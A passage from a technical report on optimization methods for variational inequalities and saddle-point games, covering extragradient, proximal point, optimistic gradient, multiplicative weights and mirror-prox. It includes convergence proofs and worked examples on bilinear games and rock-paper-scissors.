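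The unit disk gives a simpler example of the same point. The disk is not a product of two separate sets, so the problem is a variational inequality but not a min-max problem of the usual kind. Its solution is still the origin. Projection onto the disk shortens a vector without changing its direction, so a projected step from distance $r$ from the origin lands at distance $\min(1, r\sqrt{1 + \eta^2})$, which is never less than $r$. Minty's version of the gap at a point $z$ is the largest value of $w_2z_1 - w_1z_2$ over $w$ in the disk, which equals $\|z\|$. The last iterate's gap therefore never falls below its starting value, for any sequence of step sizes.

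*Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (Yao, Jolaoso and colleagues, September 2026) proves a similar result for methods that avoid projection onto the feasible set, which can take a lot of computation. Its single-step method replaces the disk with a local linear approximation that, at a point on or beyond the circle, forbids only velocities that point outward. The rotation field is tangential, so this rule never changes the step, and the iterates drift out of the disk. For every start other than the origin and every sequence of step sizes between 0 and $1/2$, the gap of the last iterate is, in the limit, at least as large as the starting distance from the origin, so the method either fails to converge or converges to a point that is not a solution.

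With a constant step size $\eta$ and true projection, the point eventually reaches the circle and then moves around it by the angle $\arctan \eta$ at every step. The average of these points tends to the center because the constraint keeps the orbit bounded, but making the last iterate converge requires a different update rule.

### Korpelevich's trial step

Korpelevich's change was to evaluate the gradient somewhere else. From $z_k$, take a trial step, compute the field at the trial point, and then go back to $z_k$ and step along that second gradient:

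$$\bar z_k = P_Z(z_k - \eta F(z_k)), \qquad z_{k+1} = P_Z(z_k - \eta F(\bar z_k)).$$

She called this the extragradient method and credited earlier authors with the idea of stabilizing a gradient process by extrapolating "prices". The second player's variables act as prices when they are Lagrange multipliers.

At the starting point $(1, 0)$, the field is $(0, -1)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the trial point is $(1, 0.5)$, which is where a descent-ascent step would land. The field at the trial point is $(0.5, -1)$, so the extragradient step from $(1, 0)$ lands at $(0.75, 0.5)$. The squared distance to the origin falls from 1 to 0.8125.

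Write $F(z) = Jz$, where $J$ is the matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. Applying $J$ twice reverses a vector, so on the unconstrained game one extragradient step is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta J(z_k - \eta J z_k) = (1 - \eta^2)z_k - \eta J z_k.$$

This is the descent-ascent step plus a step of size $\eta^2\|z_k\|$ straight towards the saddle point. It is also the plain gradient step for the curved game of the previous section with $\mu = \eta$, so the trial step uses the coupling between the players to produce the effect of curvature. Korpelevich mentions another approach, which replaces the function with one that has the same saddle point and better stability. On a bilinear game, her method has the same effect without needing to know where the saddle point is.

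Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $(1 - \eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. At $\eta = 0.5$ this factor is 0.8125, so ten steps from distance 1 reduce the squared distance to 0.125, while ten steps of descent-ascent increase it to 9.31.

### The proof for any closed convex set

The theorem covers far more than this game. Let $Z$ be any closed convex set, let $F$ be monotone and Lipschitz with constant $L$ on $Z$, and suppose the variational inequality has a solution. If $0 < \eta < 1/L$, then the last iterate $z_k$ converges to a solution from any starting point. Korpelevich proved the theorem for saddle points and then observed that her proof used nothing specific to them. The general result is Theorem 12.1.11 in Facchinei and Pang.

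The unconstrained case shows the mechanism. A plain gradient step on a monotone field can add $\eta^2\|F(z_k)\|^2$ to the squared distance, with nothing to offset it. *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) has a short derivation of what happens with a trial step instead:

$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2\|F(z_k)\|^2 + \eta^2\|F(z_k) - F(\bar z_k)\|^2.$$

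The term $\eta^2\|F(z_k)\|^2$ now has a minus sign. The last term, which measures how much the field changes over the trial step, offsets part of this decrease, but the Lipschitz condition keeps it smaller than $\eta^2\|F(z_k)\|^2$ when $\eta L < 1$.

Korpelevich's proof handles the projections as well. It rests on one consequence of the projection inequality: if $p = P_Z(u)$, then $\|p - z\|^2 \le \|u - z\|^2 - \|u - p\|^2$ for every $z \in Z$. Let $z^*$ be any solution, and apply this with $u = z_k - \eta F(\bar z_k)$, $p = z_{k+1}$ and $z = z^*$. Expanding both squares gives

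$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \|z_k - z_{k+1}\|^2 + 2\eta\langle F(\bar z_k), z^* - z_{k+1}\rangle.$$

Now comes the only use of monotonicity. It puts $z^*$ in Minty's form, so $\langle F(\bar z_k), \bar z_k - z^*\rangle \ge 0$, and we may replace $z^*$ by $\bar z_k$ in the last inner product without making the right side smaller. Next, write $z_k - z_{k+1}$ as $(z_k - \bar z_k) + (\bar z_k - z_{k+1})$ and expand its square. Collecting the inner products leaves

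$$\begin{aligned}\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le{}& \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \|z_k - \bar z_k\|^2 - \|\bar z_k - z_{k+1}\|^2 \\ &+ 2\langle z_k - \eta F(\bar z_k) - \bar z_k,\ z_{k+1} - \bar z_k\rangle.\end{aligned}$$

Split the remaining inner product in two by adding and subtracting $\eta F(z_k)$. One part is $\langle z_k - \eta F(z_k) - \bar z_k,\ z_{k+1} - \bar z_k\rangle$. It is at most zero, because $\bar z_k$ is the projection of $z_k - \eta F(z_k)$ and $z_{k+1}$ lies in $Z$. The other part is

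$$\eta\langle F(z_k) - F(\bar z_k),\ z_{k+1} - \bar z_k\rangle \le \eta L\,\|z_k - \bar z_k\|\,\|z_{k+1} - \bar z_k\|.$$

Twice that product is at most $\eta^2L^2\|z_k - \bar z_k\|^2 + \|z_{k+1} - \bar z_k\|^2$. The second of these terms cancels, and what is left is the key inequality:

$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - (1 - \eta^2L^2)\,\|z_k - \bar z_k\|^2.$$

So each iteration reduces the squared distance to every solution by at least $1 - \eta^2L^2$ times the squared length of the trial step. The trial steps therefore shrink to zero. As in the co-coercive proof, some subsequence then converges to a solution, and the whole sequence converges to the same solution.

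On $f = xy$ the key inequality holds with equality. The trial step has squared length $\eta^2\|z_k\|^2$, and subtracting $(1 - \eta^2)\eta^2\|z_k\|^2$ from $\|z_k\|^2$ gives $(1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)\|z_k\|^2$, the same factor as before. The step-size bound $1/L$ is also sharp. Here $L = 1$, and at $\eta = 1$ the method started from $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and back to $(1, 0)$, which is the four-point cycle from the first section. For any larger $\eta$ the iterates diverge.

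The proof needs only Minty's form at the trial points, so it doesn't require monotonicity. Facchinei and Pang state the theorem for pseudo-monotone fields, where $\langle F(u), v - u\rangle \ge 0$ implies $\langle F(v), v - u\rangle \ge 0$. For example, $F(u) = 1/(1 + u)$ on the positive numbers is pseudo-monotone but decreasing, so not monotone. *On the Weak Convergence of the Extragradient Method* (Vuong, 2018) extends the result to infinite-dimensional spaces under a further continuity assumption. In that setting the iterates converge only weakly, meaning that their inner products with each fixed vector converge.

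### Choosing the step without knowing L

The theorem assumes that someone knows $L$. A procedure from Khobotov (1987), which Yu (2022), in *Extragradient*, sets out in lecture notes, removes that requirement. Start with a generous step, compute the trial point, and halve the step until

$$\eta \le \beta\,\frac{\|z_k - \bar z_k\|}{\|F(z_k) - F(\bar z_k)\|}$$

for a fixed $\beta$ below 1. This is the only place where the proof used the Lipschitz condition, so the key inequality survives with $\beta^2$ in place of $\eta^2L^2$. It is enough for $F$ to be Lipschitz on each bounded region, since the iterates stay in one.

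*Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for $(L_0,L_1)$-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities* (2026) takes another approach to fields with no global Lipschitz constant. It lets the constant grow with the norm of $F$, adapts the step size to the current point, and bounds the gap of the averaged iterate.

The theorem also applies to the example that closed the previous section, $x^4/4 + xy - y^4/4$, where plain gradient steps of constant size end up circling the saddle point. On the square $[-1, 1]^2$ the field has a Lipschitz constant below 4, so the theorem guarantees that extragradient with a step size of 0.1 converges to the saddle point.

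The extra gradient doesn't help when minimizing a single convex function. Korpelevich pointed out that the gradient method already converges there, with steps up to $2/L$ rather than extragradient's $1/L$, and Yu adds that extragradient doubles the computation per step for essentially the same rate.

### How fast it is on bilinear games, and with curvature

The key inequality alone does not give a rate, because the trial step could be tiny while the solution is far away. In an unconstrained bilinear game whose coupling matrix $B$ is square and invertible, however, the trial step has length at least $\eta\|z_k - z^*\|/\|B^{-1}\|$. Substituting this into the key inequality shows that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

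Korpelevich proved this for linear programs, where the players minimize and maximize $\langle c, x\rangle + \langle b, y\rangle - \langle x, Ay\rangle$ over non-negative vectors, assuming a unique saddle point. After finitely many steps, the coordinates that are zero at the saddle point become zero and stay there. The others then follow linear equations with an invertible matrix $B$ cut out of $A$. From then on each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

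$$q(\eta) = 1 - \frac{\eta^2}{\|B^{-1}\|^2}\big(1 - \eta^2\|A\|^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2\,\|A\|)$, where it equals $1 - 1/(4\|A\|^2\|B^{-1}\|^2)$.

We can check this on $xy$ by moving the saddle point to $(1, 1)$ so that the game satisfies her assumptions. The game becomes $(x - 1)(y - 1)$, and both norms are 1. The formula then gives $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, the exact factor found above. The best step size, about 0.707, gives a factor of 0.75, so the millionfold reduction in squared distance takes about 48 steps.

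Extragradient is slow on bilinear games when the couplings differ widely in strength. In $x_1y_1 + 0.1\,x_2y_2$, the strong pair limits the step size, so the weak pair moves slowly. At the best step size for Korpelevich's bound, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 0.9975. The actual factor for the weak pair is about 0.995, so reducing its squared distance by a factor of a million takes about 2,770 steps.

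With curvature restored, in the game $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$ with $\mu = 0.1$, an extragradient step with $\eta = 0.5$ multiplies the squared distance by 0.696. A millionfold reduction takes about 39 steps, or 78 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1,390 for descent-ascent with its best step size. For $\mu = 0.01$, extragradient takes about 62 steps and descent-ascent about 138,000. Extragradient needs far fewer steps because it uses the coupling term $xy$ as well as the curvature to converge, while descent-ascent relies on the curvature alone.

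The general guarantee for strongly monotone fields is weaker than these numbers. Wadia and colleagues keep the strong monotonicity term in the convergence proof and obtain a factor of $1 - \mu/(4L)$ with the step $1/(2(L + \mu))$. For $\mu = 0.1$ this guarantees the millionfold reduction in about 550 steps. The number of steps now grows like $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$, and dependence on $\kappa$ is unavoidable for extragradient with steps of this size. For example, adding a second pair of variables with the same curvature and no coupling leaves $\mu$ and $L$ unchanged, but the new pair has no rotation to exploit and needs about 142 steps at $\eta = 0.5$. A later section covers extragradient's worst-case guarantee when there is no curvature.

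### The proximal point method

Extragradient looks like a trick until one sees the method it imitates. The proximal point method uses the gradient at the point where the step ends:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(z_{k+1}).$$

Wadia and colleagues motivate it by running a bad method backward. Stepping along $+F$ from two different points always pushes them apart, or at least never brings them closer, when $F$ is monotone. The proximal step undoes such a step, so it can only bring points together. The same calculation that failed for plain gradient steps now gives

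$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2\|F(z_{k+1})\|^2$$

for every $\eta > 0$, with no Lipschitz condition. They credit the method in this form to Rockafellar's 1976 paper, and Mokhtari and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Rate of $\mathcal{O}(1/k)$ for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, trace it further back to Martinet in 1970.

On $xy$ the implicit equation has an explicit solution:

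$$x_{k+1} = \frac{x_k - \eta y_k}{1 + \eta^2}, \qquad y_{k+1} = \frac{y_k + \eta x_k}{1 + \eta^2}.$$

This is the descent-ascent step followed by division by $1 + \eta^2$. It multiplies the squared distance by $1/(1 + \eta^2)$, whereas descent-ascent multiplies it by $1 + \eta^2$. The factor is 0.8 at $\eta = 0.5$, and at $\eta = 10$ three steps achieve the millionfold reduction.

The catch is that in most games nobody can solve the implicit equation exactly. Each proximal step is itself a game, in which the players look for the saddle point of

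$$f(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|x - x_k\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|y - y_k\|^2.$$

This inner game has curvature $1/\eta$ for both players, so plain gradient steps solve it. But with $\eta = 10$ and $f = xy$, the curvature is 0.1, and a large proximal step only moves the difficulty into the inner game, which is, up to a shift, the one that needs about 1,390 plain steps for a millionfold reduction.

We can approximate the proximal step with less computation by guessing $z_{k+1}$ and repeatedly substituting the guess into the right-hand side. Starting from the guess $z_k$, one substitution gives $z_k - \eta F(z_k)$, which is descent-ascent. Substituting that point gives the extragradient step. If $\eta L < 1$, further substitutions converge to the exact proximal step. On $xy$ with $\eta = 0.5$, one to four substitutions multiply the squared distance to the solution by 1.25, 0.8125, 0.703 and 0.801,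 and the factors settle at 0.8. Descent-ascent moves away from the solution because the first substitution leaves out the inward pull, which the second adds.

The pull is of order $\eta^2$, so as the step size goes to zero, descent-ascent, extragradient and the proximal point method all tend to the same flow, which circles the saddle point at a constant distance. Wadia and colleagues distinguish the methods by taking a limit that keeps terms of the next order in $\eta$. The derivative matrix of $F$ then appears in the equation for extragradient but not in the one for descent-ascent. Extragradient therefore converges on this game only because its steps are finite, and very small steps make it slow. At $\eta = 0.01$, the millionfold reduction takes about 138,000 steps.

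### Popov's method and optimistic gradients

Extragradient computes two gradients per step. In 1980 Popov saved one of them by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point:

$$\bar z_k = P_Z(z_k - \eta F(\bar z_{k-1})), \qquad z_{k+1} = P_Z(z_k - \eta F(\bar z_k)).$$

Only $F(\bar z_k)$ is new at each iteration. Without constraints we can eliminate the $z_k$ altogether, because $\bar z_{k+1} = z_{k+1} - \eta F(\bar z_k)$ and $z_k = \bar z_k + \eta F(\bar z_{k-1})$. The trial points then follow the rule

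$$\bar z_{k+1} = \bar z_k - 2\eta F(\bar z_k) + \eta F(\bar z_{k-1}),$$

which is the optimistic gradient method. Its name comes from online learning, where a learner acts on a prediction of the next gradient. The prediction here is $2F(\bar z_k) - F(\bar z_{k-1})$, which assumes that the field will change over the next step as much as it changed over the last one. If the prediction were exact, the step would be a proximal point step. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, turn this into a proof technique. They treat both methods as the proximal point method plus an error, and get linear convergence for both on bilinear games and on games with curvature for both players.

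The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium at each step on $xy$. For the optimistic method, this is the long-run factor, which equals $(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2})/2$ for step sizes $\eta$ up to 0.5.

| Step size | Descent-ascent | Extragradient | Optimistic | Proximal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 1.090 | 0.918 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
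| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.813 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 0.707 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 1.707 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 3.732 | 0.500 |

At $\eta = 0.5$ Popov's method converges quickly. Starting with $\bar z_{-1} = z_0$ at distance 1, ten steps bring the squared distance of $z_k$ down to 0.018, and the millionfold reduction takes 27 steps and 27 gradients. But 0.5 happens to suit this game, and the method converges for a narrower range of step sizes than extragradient does. It diverges once $\eta$ passes $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, because an old gradient is less accurate when the players turn quickly.

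Popov's method still needs two projections per iteration, as extragradient does. Yu lists a variant by Tseng (2000) that needs two gradients and one projection, and another from the work on generative networks that needs one of each.

### The return through generative networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces samples such as images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real data. Training with plain gradient steps was often unstable, and around 2018 researchers returned to the bilinear game to find out why. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on $\langle x, y\rangle$ diverges from every starting point where $x$ and $y$ are both nonzero, much as Korpelevich had noted four decades earlier. They also proved that the last iterate of the optimistic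 method converges to the solutions of $\langle x, Ay\rangle$.

In their theorem, the step size depended on the target accuracy. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2018) showed that for square, invertible coupling matrices, the last iterate converges exponentially with a fixed step size that does not depend on the accuracy, matching earlier simulations.

In *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) returned to the extragradient method, using a version that allows non-Euclidean measures of distance, which Nemirovski had studied in 2004 under the name mirror-prox. They proved that the distance to a solution falls at every step for a class of problems that includes bilinear games and some games that are not convex-concave. They also found that adding an extra-gradient step to Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, could improve training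 considerably. They studied the last iterate because the inequality that makes averaging work fails for nonconvex networks.

Computing time mattered too, since every gradient of a large network requires a backward pass through all its layers. In 2018, Gidel and colleagues proposed storing the gradient from the previous trial step and reusing it, which saves computation in the same way as Popov's 1980 method.

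## Rock-paper-scissors: matrix games on polyhedral sets

In a matrix game, each player has finitely many actions and chooses a probability vector over them. The payoff is $f(x, y) = \langle x, Ay\rangle$, where $A$ holds the first player's losses, $x$ ranges over the simplex $\Delta_m$ (non-negative vectors of length $m$ whose entries sum to 1), and $y$ ranges over $\Delta_n$. The field is $F(z) = (Ay, -A^\top x)$. For rock-paper-scissors,

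$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the only equilibrium is for both players to give every action probability $1/3$.

Like $xy$, this game has no curvature, so the extragradient theorem covers it but the theorems for plain gradient steps do not. The simplex has a natural measure of distance that improves the guarantees when there are many actions, and its flat faces make the last iterate converge geometrically.

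### Multiplicative weights

The standard method for matrix games multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on how well the action just did, then rescales:

$$x_{k+1}(i) \propto x_k(i)\,e^{-\eta (Ay_k)(i)}, \qquad y_{k+1}(j) \propto y_k(j)\,e^{\eta (A^\top x_k)(j)}.$$

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) developed the multiplicative weights method for repeated games from earlier work on online prediction. Their journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), also uses it to prove von Neumann's min-max theorem. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* relates it to fictitious play, an older scheme in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Multiplicative weights is a softened version of fictitious play.

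The right distance for this method is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(x, x') = \sum_i x(i)\ln\big(x(i)/x'(i)\big)$. Substituting the update rule gives, for any fixed $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(x, x_{k+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(x, x_k) = \eta\langle x, Ay_k\rangle + \ln\sum_i x_k(i)\,e^{-\eta(Ay_k)(i)}.$$

If the entries of $A$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, the logarithm is at least $-\eta\langle x_k, Ay_k\rangle$ and at most $-\eta\langle x_k, Ay_k\rangle + \eta^2/2$. The upper bound shows that the averages converge, and the lower bound shows that the last iterate does not.

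Take the upper bound first. Summing over $K$ steps from the uniform start, where $\mathrm{KL}(x, x_0) \le \ln m$, gives

$$\sum_{k}\langle x_k - x, Ay_k\rangle \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K}{2}.$$

The same inequality holds for the other player, with $\ln n$ in place of $\ln m$. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by $K$ shows that the duality gap of the averaged strategies is at most $(\ln m + \ln n)/(\eta K) + \eta$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, this bound goes to zero like $1/\sqrt K$. The gap is never smaller than the min-max value minus the max-min value, so the two values are equal, which is von Neumann's theorem.

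For the lower bound, let $x$ and $y$ be the equilibrium strategies of rock-paper-scissors. Then $Ay^* = 0$ and $A^\top x^* = 0$, and the players' remaining terms cancel, so the total divergence from equilibrium never falls, and it rises strictly unless the players are already at the equilibrium. To leading order, the increase is $\eta^2/2$ times the sum of the two players' payoff variances, each taken under that player's own strategy.

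For example, let $x = (\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, let $y$ be uniform, and take $\eta = 0.5$. The second player shifts towards paper, the first player does not move, and the divergence from equilibrium rises from 0.0566 to 0.0618. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance by about $1 + \eta^2/3$. For 10,000 steps from this start, a step size of about 0.016 gives the best bound on the averages, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.032. With that step size, the squared distance of the last iterate from equilibrium more than doubles over the run.

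In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that play moves away from an interior equilibrium (one that gives every action positive probability) and towards the boundary. This holds even with decreasing step sizes, different step sizes for the two players, and networks of more than two players.

### Mirror-prox and the entropy distance

The multiplicative weights step is a gradient step with a different distance. It solves

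$$x_{k+1} = \arg\min_{x \in \Delta_m}\ \eta\langle Ay_k, x\rangle + \mathrm{KL}(x, x_k).$$

Replacing the KL term with $\tfrac12\|x - x_k\|^2$ gives the projected gradient step. Nemirovski's mirror-prox method (2004) is extragradient with the KL term in both steps, and $\bar z_k$ is again the trial point. Neither step needs a projection, because rescaling keeps the probabilities on the simplex. In the example above, one mirror-prox step lowers the divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0519.

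Write $D(z, z')$ for the sum of the two players' KL divergences. Combining the optimality conditions of the two steps gives

$$\begin{aligned}\eta\langle F(\bar z_k), \bar z_k - z\rangle \le{}& D(z, z_k) - D(z, z_{k+1}) - D(\bar z_k, z_k) - D(z_{k+1}, \bar z_k) \\ &+ \eta\langle F(\bar z_k) - F(z_k),\ \bar z_k - z_{k+1}\rangle.\end{aligned}$$

The rest follows Korpelevich's proof with different norms. Pinsker's inequality says that $\mathrm{KL}(x, x') \ge \tfrac12\|x - x'\|_1^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. A change in $y$ of size $\|y - y'\|_1$ changes every entry of $Ay$ by at most $a\|y - y'\|_1$, where $a$ is the largest absolute entry of $A$. So $a$ takes the place of the Lipschitz constant, and for $\eta \le 1/a$ the last three terms add up to at most zero. Summing over $K$ steps from the uniform start with $\eta = 1/a$, and using the fact that $f$ is linear in each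 player's strategy, gives

$$\text{gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \le \frac{a(\ln m + \ln n)}{K},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the trial points.

The number of actions enters only through the logarithms $\ln m$ and $\ln n$, which are the largest possible KL divergences from the uniform strategies. Sakos also derives a $1/K$ guarantee for the averages of Euclidean extragradient. For matrix games started from the uniform strategies, that bound is roughly $L/K$, with $L = \|A\|$. If each player has a million actions and every payoff is $\pm1$, then $L$ is at least 1,000, whereas $\ln m + \ln n$ is about 27.6.

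In rock-paper-scissors, from the starting point above, mirror-prox is guaranteed to bring the gap of the averages below 0.01 within 249 iterations, or 498 evaluations of the field. The bound for multiplicative weights guarantees the same gap only after about 99,400 evaluations.

Storing the previous gradient saves one evaluation per iteration, as in Popov's method. The result is optimistic multiplicative weights, which replaces $Ay_k$ in the update with $2Ay_k - Ay_{k-1}$. Its averages also converge at a rate of $1/K$. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that its last iterate converges too when the equilibrium is unique.

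### Error bounds on polyhedra

The simplex is a polyhedron: a finite number of linear equations and inequalities define it. The field of a matrix game is affine, meaning that $F(z) = Mz + q$ for some matrix $M$ and vector $q$. Together these two facts give an error bound. There are constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ such that

$$\text{dist}(z, Z^*) \le C\,\|z - P_Z(z - F(z))\|$$

for every $z$ in $Z$ whose natural residual is at most $\epsilon$, where $Z^*$ is the set of solutions.

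This bound holds even when $F$ is not monotone, whereas the similar bound earlier in the report required strong monotonicity. Luo and Tseng (1992) proved the affine case in *Error Bound and Convergence Analysis of Matrix Splitting Algorithms*, then learned that it also follows from a 1981 result by Robinson. Chapter 6 of Facchinei and Pang covers error bounds in general.

The proof relies on a 1952 lemma of Hoffman, which bounds the distance from a point to the solutions of a linear system by a constant times the amount by which the point violates the system. Let $p = P_Z(z - F(z))$, and call a constraint active if it holds with equality at $p$.

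1. For each choice of active constraints, the points $z$ and $p$ satisfy a linear system. Adding the equation $z = p$ turns it into a system whose solutions solve the variational inequality.
2. If the residual is small enough, the active constraints at $z$ are also active at some exact solution. Otherwise there would be points with residuals tending to zero and the same active constraints, and Hoffman's lemma would produce a limit that is a solution with exactly those constraints active.
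3. So $z$ violates a solvable linear system only by the length of $z - p$, which is the residual. Hoffman's lemma puts an exact solution within a constant times that length.
4. There are finitely many choices of active constraints, so the largest of the constants works for all of them.

Flat faces are essential here. If a single player minimizes $\tfrac12(u - 1)^2$ over the unit disk of points $(u, v)$, the gradient is affine and the only solution is $(1, 0)$. A point on the circle 0.1 radians from the solution is at distance about 0.1, but its residual is only about 0.0005. The ratio of distance to residual grows without limit as the point approaches the solution along the circle.

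The bound can also fail far from the solutions if the polyhedron is unbounded. Luo and Tseng show this with an example on the quadrant $u, v \ge 0$. The same happens there for the field $F(u, v) = (v - 1,\ u + v - 2)$, whose solutions are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. At the points $(\theta, 1)$ with $\theta \ge 2$, the residual is always 1, but the distance to the solutions grows without limit as $\theta$ increases. On a bounded set such as a product of simplices, the bound extends to every point. *Convergence of SVRG-Extragradient for Variational Inequalities* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2023) extends it by replacing $C$ with $\max(C, \operatorname{diam}(Z)/\epsilon)$.

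### Geometric convergence of extragradient

Extragradient's key inequality from the previous section says that each iteration reduces the squared distance to every solution by at least $1 - \eta^2L^2$ times the squared length of the trial step. The trial step $z_k - \bar z_k$ is itself a residual, computed with step size $\eta$ instead of 1. For $\eta \le 1$ it is at least $\eta$ times the natural residual, so

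$$\|z_k - \bar z_k\| \ge \frac{\eta}{C}\,\text{dist}(z_k, Z^*).$$

Now apply the key inequality with $z^*$ chosen as the solution nearest to $z_k$. The next point is at least as close to $Z^*$ as it is to that particular solution, which gives

$$\text{dist}(z_{k+1}, Z^*)^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta^2(1 - \eta^2L^2)}{C^2}\Big)\,\text{dist}(z_k, Z^*)^2.$$

With $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2 L)$ the factor is $1 - 1/(4L^2C^2)$. This is Korpelevich's factor for linear programs with $C$ in place of $\|B^{-1}\|$, but it holds without assuming a unique solution. Tseng's 1995 paper *On linear convergence of iterative methods for the variational inequality problem* used error bounds in this way for extragradient, the proximal point method and others.

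Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, $L = \sqrt3$ and $C = 1/\sqrt3$, so the factor is 0.75. Reducing the squared distance a millionfold therefore takes about 48 steps, as it did for $xy$. The theorem also covers games with several moves and hidden cards, such as poker, because their payoffs are also bilinear on polyhedra.

The constant $C$ can be enormous even in tiny games. Take a game with two actions per player,

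$$A_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + \delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

from Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. Its only equilibrium is $x^* = \big(\tfrac{1}{1+\delta}, \tfrac{\delta}{1+\delta}\big)$ and $y^* = \big(\tfrac{1}{2(1+\delta)}, \tfrac{1+2\delta}{2(1+\delta)}\big)$. For small $\delta$, the first player almost always chooses the first row, and the second player mixes almost evenly.

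Suppose $\delta = 0.01$, the first player always picks row one, and the second always picks column two. The players are at distance 0.70 from the equilibrium, but the residual is only 0.0071, so $C$ is at least 99. In general, $C$ grows at least like $1/\delta$. The guaranteed factor then gives a millionfold reduction only after about 710,000 steps.

The method itself does much better. With $\eta = 0.5$, it takes about 200 steps to slide along the edge of the feasible set until it is near the equilibrium, and about 100 more to spiral in. But the slide takes about $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps, so no bound on the time to get close holds for all $2 \times 2$ games with payoffs between 0 and 1. During the slide the duality gap is at most $\delta$, so the players have almost nothing to gain by deviating, even though they are far from equilibrium.

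### Optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow

Because a point far from equilibrium can have a tiny gap, a method might still guarantee a small gap in every game of a given size. The optimistic gradient method does, since the gap of its last iterate falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Cai and colleagues used $A_\delta$ to prove that optimistic multiplicative weights has no such guarantee, though many people had expected one.

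Both players start from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and use a constant step size $\eta$. Here $x[1]$ and $y[1]$ are the probabilities of the first row and the first column.

1. At first the first row has the smaller loss, so $x[1]$ rises past its equilibrium value $1/(1+\delta)$. Meanwhile the first column does badly, and $y[1]$ falls below $\tfrac12$ by an amount that does not depend on $\delta$.
2. Now the second player prefers the first column, but only by $\delta$ per step at most. It takes on the order of $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps for $y[1]$ to climb back. During all of them the first row keeps outperforming the second, and the first player's accumulated preference for it grows in proportion to $1/\delta$.
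3. When $y[1]$ passes its equilibrium value, the first player should start moving to the second row. But the probabilities depend on the sum of all past losses, and each new loss can cancel only a bounded part of that sum. So $x[1]$ stays almost exactly 1 for another $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps or so, and $y[1]$ overshoots to a constant above $\tfrac12$.

At that moment the first player would gain a constant amount by switching rows, so the duality gap is at least a constant after a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta$. We can make this happen as late as we like by shrinking $\delta$. Therefore no bound that depends only on the number of actions and $T$, and tends to zero as $T$ grows, can hold for the last iterate in all games.

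The method does converge on each fixed $A_\delta$, in cycles that slowly shrink. For $\delta = 0.01$, $x[1]$ came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues had to simulate the game with 1,000 digits of precision.

The optimistic gradient method avoids the overshoot because projection discards whatever would push a probability past 1, so $x[1]$ starts falling as soon as the first player's losses change sign. Cai and colleagues call this forgetting. They prove that several other methods that choose each strategy from the sum of all past losses are slow in the same way. One of these uses a squared Euclidean penalty, so entropy is not the cause. They connect the result to poker programs, where regret matching performs much worse than regret matching$^+$, a variant that does not let negative totals build up.

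Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, bounded the method's progress in games with a unique interior equilibrium. With a small enough step size $\eta$, each step lowers the KL divergence from equilibrium by between $\eta^2/20$ and $5\eta^2/4$ times the same variance that determines how much the divergence increases under plain multiplicative weights. A player who almost always picks the same action has almost no variance, so progress nearly stops near the boundary.

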